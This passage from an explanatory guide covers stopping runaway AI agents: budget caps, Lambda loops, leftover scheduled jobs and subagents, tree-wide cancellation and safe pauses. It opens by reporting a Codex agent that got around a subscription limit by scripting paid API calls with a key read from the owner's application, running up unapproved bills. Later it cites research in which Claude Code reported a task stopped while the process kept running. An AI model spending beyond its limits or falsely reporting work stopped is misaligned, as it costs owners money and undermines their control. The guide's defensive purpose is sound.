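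One session reached the subscription's limit. Codex showed a message that the limit would reset on July 25, but the work continued because the agent had written scripts that called OpenAI's paid API directly. The scripts used a key from the settings file of dev112's own application, several folders above the one where the session was running. dev112 had forbidden the agent to use the ChatGPT website but hadn't thought to mention the API.

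On July 19, the scripts made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, costing about $453. They could also use Google's Gemini, and Google billed dev112 as well. The same Gemini key served the application's customers, so the agent's share of that bill is unknown.

This wasn't strictly a runaway, because the batch had an end and the owner wanted the results. The owner just hadn't agreed to pay for them that way. A real runaway could bypass a subscription limit in the same way, just as easily.

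dev112 had set several other controls: a $600 monthly limit at OpenAI, alerts at 80% and 100% of it, and a $600 maximum on automatic top-ups. The July bill still came to $812.47. OpenAI lets customers enter a monthly limit without turning on enforcement, which could explain the difference, but dev112 doesn't say whether such a switch was available or on. During the incident, OpenAI charged dev112's card three times to top up the balance, for a total of $329.25.

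Codex's request log didn't include the calls either, because separate Python programs had made them. A budget inside the agent's harness would have missed them for the same reason, and so would TokenOps unless the scripts called the model through its wrapper. A limit on the key would have applied to the calls whichever program made them. The surest protection would have been to keep the key where the agent couldn't read it.

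The owner therefore has to list everything the agent could use to spend money. That includes the subscription, any paid extension to it, each provider's keys, automatic top-ups and any cloud account where the agent can rent servers. Anthropic, for example, sells usage credits for work beyond a Claude subscription, with a separate monthly cap and optional automatic top-ups. An owner who watched only the subscription's limit could miss that spending.

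### Useful work cut off halfway

Every hard cap will sometimes stop work that the owner wanted. Suppose a report would cost $10.40 in total and the cap is $10. The cap saves 40 cents, but if the agent hasn't stored any of its work, the owner has spent $10 and has no report.

If a spending cap interrupts a business's application, the interruption may cost far more than the model calls. Willison considers the objection that companies don't want their applications to fail because of a budget, but expects most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. He wants hard caps on by default, with a clear option to remove them. That seems right for a personal project, but a hospital might reasonably accept the bill to keep its booking system running.

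Some caps can also delete the owner's work. If the owner of a paused AWS project does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. One of AWS's optional early controls can delete a customised AI model, which the owner would have to retrain. AWS recommends its limits mainly for learning and experiments, and for live services only where a brief pause is acceptable.

A cap does less harm if the run can resume. The agent could save its work after each step, so the owner of the unfinished report could add 40 cents and continue. The platform could also hold back a small part of the budget, much as EIP-150 reserves some gas for a contract that calls another. With 50 cents in reserve, the agent could stop its research at $9.50, save its files and tell the owner how much more it needs.

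## Stopping a runaway that has already begun

An owner who notices a runaway before any cap takes effect has to stop it by hand. Ending the run they can see often isn't enough, because the next one may already be queued or scheduled, or a message already sent to another agent may trigger it.

### Stopping a Lambda function

AWS gives three steps for a function caught in a loop:

1. Set the function's available concurrency, the number of copies that can run at once, to zero. The Throttle button in the Lambda console does this.
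2. Remove or disable the trigger.
3. Correct the code that writes back to the resource that starts the function.

The first step takes seconds and works for every trigger the function has. It blocks only new runs, so those already started will presumably finish, and each may send another message to the queue. A thumbnail function would finish almost at once, but a slow function could keep running for up to 15 minutes.

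The second step, disabling the trigger, keeps the waiting messages in the queue. If the queue stays connected to a throttled function, Lambda may keep taking out messages that it can't process. Genuine orders could then use up their permitted deliveries and end up in the dead-letter queue with the looping messages.

Deleting the faulty code alone may not end the loop, because the messages stay in the queue. AWS also gives the connection between the queue and the function its own ID, and the owner has to disable that connection separately. If the owner later installs a new version with the same wrong setting, the waiting messages will start the loop again. In a loop of two functions, such as Main and Next, deleting Main leaves Next to process the messages in its own queue and send more to Main's.

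After correcting the code, the owner still has to deal with the backlog. Suppose the order system's source queue holds 5,000 messages: 1,000 new orders and 4,000 that have been through the function at least once. Emptying the queue would lose the new orders, but running the corrected function on all the messages might charge some customers twice. The owner could move the messages to a separate queue, compare them with the record of completed orders, and return only the unprocessed ones. Before restoring normal concurrency, it would be sensible to limit the function to one running copy, send one test order and confirm that it reaches the destination queue.

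AWS recommends attaching a dead-letter queue to the source queue for messages that keep failing. A dead-letter queue attached to the function receives only failed asynchronous calls, so it wouldn't catch these orders.

The faulty function must not also take messages from the dead-letter queue, because every message that SQS moves there would start the function again and create a second loop. If the owner had disabled only the original trigger, the function would then restart as soon as its concurrency rose above zero.

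### What remains after an agent's session ends

An agent can leave behind scheduled jobs, working subagents, background processes and messages that will wake other agents. The table lists ways to find and stop each in Claude Code and OpenClaw.

| What remains | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | Ask for the task list (CronList), then delete by ID (CronDelete) | `openclaw automations` |
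| Subagents | Ctrl+X Ctrl+K, twice within three seconds, kills all those in the background of the session | `/subagents list`, then `/subagents kill` with an ID or `all` |
| Background processes | TaskStop, then a check of the computer's own process list | Switch off the watcher, then check the process list |
| Messages to other agents | Find the receiving session with `claude agents` and stop it | Stop the subagent before it reports back |

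Closing Claude Code pauses its scheduled tasks without deleting them. According to Anthropic, resuming the session restores tasks made with CronCreate, except recurring tasks that have expired and one-time tasks whose time has passed. It does not restore background commands or a loop in which the model chooses its own delays.

A user connected to a background session can also leave such a loop running by accident, because pressing Ctrl+C twice disconnects the user but the next run still starts on schedule. The user has to press Esc first to stop the loop. Anthropic's `claude agents` command lists all the user's background sessions in every project, which helps if the user has forgotten where the loop is.

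In Claude Code, the model lists and deletes scheduled tasks with the tools CronList and CronDelete, so the user has to ask the agent to cancel its own work. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON=1` stops existing tasks without the agent's help by turning off the scheduler, but it also makes both tools unavailable. Tasks that haven't expired will presumably return if the user removes the setting and resumes the session. The setting applies only to tasks that belong to sessions, so the user needs to check separately for jobs scheduled in Anthropic's cloud or desktop app.

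Owners can manage OpenClaw's stored jobs with the command `openclaw automations` or its older name, `openclaw cron`, according to OpenClaw's *Automations*. A separate register, described in OpenClaw's *Automation and tasks*, records each scheduled run and each subagent. By default it sends no notifications about scheduled runs, so an owner may not notice them without looking. Cancelling a run doesn't delete its job, which may start another run tomorrow.

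Restarting OpenClaw can also restart a runaway subagent. When the Gateway restarts, OpenClaw automatically resumes recently interrupted subagents from their saved conversations. It can do this even if the Gateway shut down without warning. This is useful after a crash, but an owner who turns the computer off and on to stop a subagent may find it working again.

Cleaning up too early can also let a runaway resume. OpenClaw keeps results that subagents couldn't deliver, and once 50 have accumulated, it blocks new subagents until someone retries or dismisses enough of those results. If the owner dismisses them while the parent agent is still running, the parent can start subagents again.

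Subagents may still be working even when the list of them is empty. According to one version of OpenClaw's documentation, a subagent with no recorded end stops counting as active after two hours, or later if its time limit is longer. In a newer version, OpenClaw counts the subagent as active for as long as it can verify that a process is still responsible for the run.

Messages are harder to cancel than jobs. Claude Code sessions can message one another on the same computer, on another computer or in the cloud, so stopping the sender doesn't withdraw a message that has already arrived. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, a subagent that finishes reports its result to the chat that requested it. Letting the subagent finish may therefore start another turn.

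### Requests to stop that may not work

Many cancel commands only send the running program a request to stop. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several systems for running agents. The Agent-to-Agent standard lets an operator cancel one task but has no command to cancel them all, and even a single cancellation may fail. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, the program that receives a cancellation may ignore it. CrewAI, a framework for groups of agents, has time and step limits but no cancel command. *Airlock* concludes that a system can force work already under way to stop only by killing a process.

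A forced stop can also be temporary. Cloudflare's *sub agents* describes a command that kills a subagent immediately but keeps its stored data. The next call to that subagent starts it again, so the owner also has to stop whatever is calling it.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested whether work reported as stopped has actually stopped. They compared AI agents with operating systems, which have reliable ways to track and end processes. They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for counterparts in agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature. They then ran experiments on three command-line agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

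One experiment tested stopping a background task by its ID, with five runs for each agent. Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex stopped the right process by sending Ctrl+C to its terminal. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them.

The fault arises because a task's ID may refer only to the shell that launched the command, and the command can keep running after the shell ends. A script like the ones Ash left running in *Agents of Chaos* could therefore disappear from the agent's task list and still be running. Li and colleagues tested particular versions, and later ones may behave differently, so it is safest to check the computer's own process list.

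They also found that the agents they studied had no counterpart to any of the six resource-accounting mechanisms on their list, which include process limits, a record of what each task uses and a token quota. Without these, an owner may struggle to identify the runaway in the first place. This finding comes from their analysis of documentation and design, while the stopping result came from an experiment.

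### Cancelling a whole tree

To stop a tree of jobs reliably, a platform must record each job's parent and an identifier shared by the whole tree. The parent records let an owner cancel a job and everything below it. With the shared identifier, the owner can find all the jobs at once, even if a finished parent has already disappeared from the records.

L3M, Amazon's agent harness, includes the parent's name in each agent's name, so an agent called `alice/main` might create `alice/main/worker`. A central ledger also records which agent created which. Eisenach and colleagues explain that when someone retires an agent, L3M also retires all its descendants, starting with the deepest. It removes each agent's working directory and deletes its permissions, so nothing can run as that agent again.

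Deleting the permissions is important because L3M can wake a sleeping agent, so an old message could restart an agent if only its current process had ended. Starting with the deepest agents is safe only if their parents can't create replacements in the meantime.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, address that problem by blocking new work first. Their method starts from the original permission under which all the jobs run:

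1. The platform retires the permission, so that no one can create new jobs or access keys under it.
2. Every service that can carry out an action starts refusing requests that depend on the old permission.
3. The platform accounts for work that those services had already accepted and for messages still on their way.

The second step is necessary because a job scheduled earlier can run without creating anything new. In the researchers' tests, a previously scheduled action still went through in two trials that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the permission. The action was refused in two trials that also blocked it at the service, in one after a restart and in one with an outdated process. The tests used no real outside services, so they support the logic of the method but don't show that cloud providers would cooperate.

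The method can confirm that no old work can act, find that some still can, or return "unknown". If a service doesn't answer, the platform must report "unknown", no matter how long it has waited. This would have prevented the kind of false success that Li and colleagues saw in Claude Code.

Cancellation is harder when projects share a subagent. Suppose one subagent is collecting data for both a pricing project and a tax project, and the owner stops the pricing project. Killing the subagent would interrupt the tax work, but leaving it running might let the pricing work continue. Zhu and Wang would let the subagent continue only under the tax project's permission, so the platform would refuse its remaining requests for the pricing project.

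Cancelling one job can also release another. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which some subtasks wait for the results of others. If the controlling model cancels a subtask, the system kills its process, marks it as cancelled and lets the waiting subtasks proceed unless the model also removes or reconnects them. This is reasonable when one search has failed and the rest of the project should go on, but it is wrong for stopping a runaway.

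### Three pending jobs and a subagent

Suppose the shop owner's price-list agent now has three pending jobs. Job A will search more suppliers' websites at 10:02, job B will check the original supplier at 11:00, and job C will send a report at 18:00. A subagent is also working. When it finishes, it will schedule a follow-up and send its results to the main agent, which is asleep. At 10:00 the owner decides to stop everything.

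| Time | Wrong order: delete the jobs first | Right order: block the whole tree first |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The owner deletes A, B and C | The owner blocks the tree's identifier, so its jobs can't start, create jobs or call the model |
| 10:01 | The job list is empty, but the subagent schedules job D and reports to the main agent | The owner stops the subagent and any processes it started |
| 10:02 | The main agent wakes, finds its jobs missing and creates A, B and C again | Job A comes due and the scheduler refuses it |
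| 10:03 | The owner looks for the subagent, but it has already finished | The owner deletes A, B and C and any undelivered messages |
| 10:04 | Four jobs are pending | The owner searches for the identifier again and finds nothing |

Killing the subagent first would not have been enough either. If the owner had then taken five minutes to find the pending jobs, job A would have started at 10:02 and could have created another subagent. With the block in place, the order of the later steps matters much less, because nothing in the tree can replace what the owner removes. The owner should leave the block on, because a delayed message or a forgotten script could otherwise restart the work.

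Claude Code's setting for disabling the scheduler comes close to the first step, but it also stops unrelated tasks in the session and doesn't stop subagents that are already working. Without a shared identifier, an owner often has to choose between stopping jobs this broadly and searching for them individually.

A block also has to take effect between one action and the next. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) compares a harness that checks for a stop once per step with one that checks before every tool starts and every model request. Checking once per step requires fewer checks, but a tool can still start after the owner has pressed Stop. The harness must also withdraw any open requests for approval. Otherwise someone could later approve an old request and start a command the owner thought had been cancelled.

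### Half-finished work and safe pauses

A forced stop can leave things in a worse state than before the work began. Suppose an agent is raising the prices of 500 products by 5% and the owner kills it after 300. The catalogue now mixes old and new prices. If the agent later restarts from the beginning, it will raise the first 300 prices twice, and one of those products that originally cost $10 will cost about $11.03 instead of $10.50.

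If the harness kills a command together with all the processes it started, it avoids the false stop in Claude Code but loses any unsaved work. A safe pause would instead block new steps, give the current one a short time to finish, and kill it only if that time runs out. The platform should keep:

- the changes made so far and the previous versions of the files;
- a list of completed steps, and any step whose result is uncertain;
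- the results that subagents have produced;
- the pending jobs, disabled but not deleted, with their instructions and parents;
- the amount spent and the reason for the stop.

Steps whose outcome is unknown need the most care. If the owner stops the agent after it sends a payment but before it records the result, repeating the step could pay the supplier twice. L3M records each action before it begins, so a later run has a record that the payment may have gone through, but someone still has to check with the bank.

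L3M keeps an agent's work and history when it retires the agent, and it can restore earlier versions of an active agent's files. It can't undo a web request or retrieve code the agent has sent to another server. Git, the program that stores the earlier versions, eventually clears out old data, so an owner has limited time to reverse a change.

If the model resumes, it also needs an accurate account of the stop. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends separate messages for a tool that never ran and one that didn't finish, since a model given no explanation has to guess. The paper lists this as an open problem, but marks several other parts of a proper stop as tested. In the catalogue example, a wrong guess could lead the agent to repeat 300 price changes.

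The time a runaway is given to finish cleanly should depend on how much it costs per minute. An extra minute would have cost the DN42 agent's operator about $4.50, which is worth paying if it saves useful work. Milkie Way's page reader cost $600 a minute in database reads at its peak, so its owner would have done better to kill it immediately and repair the data afterwards.
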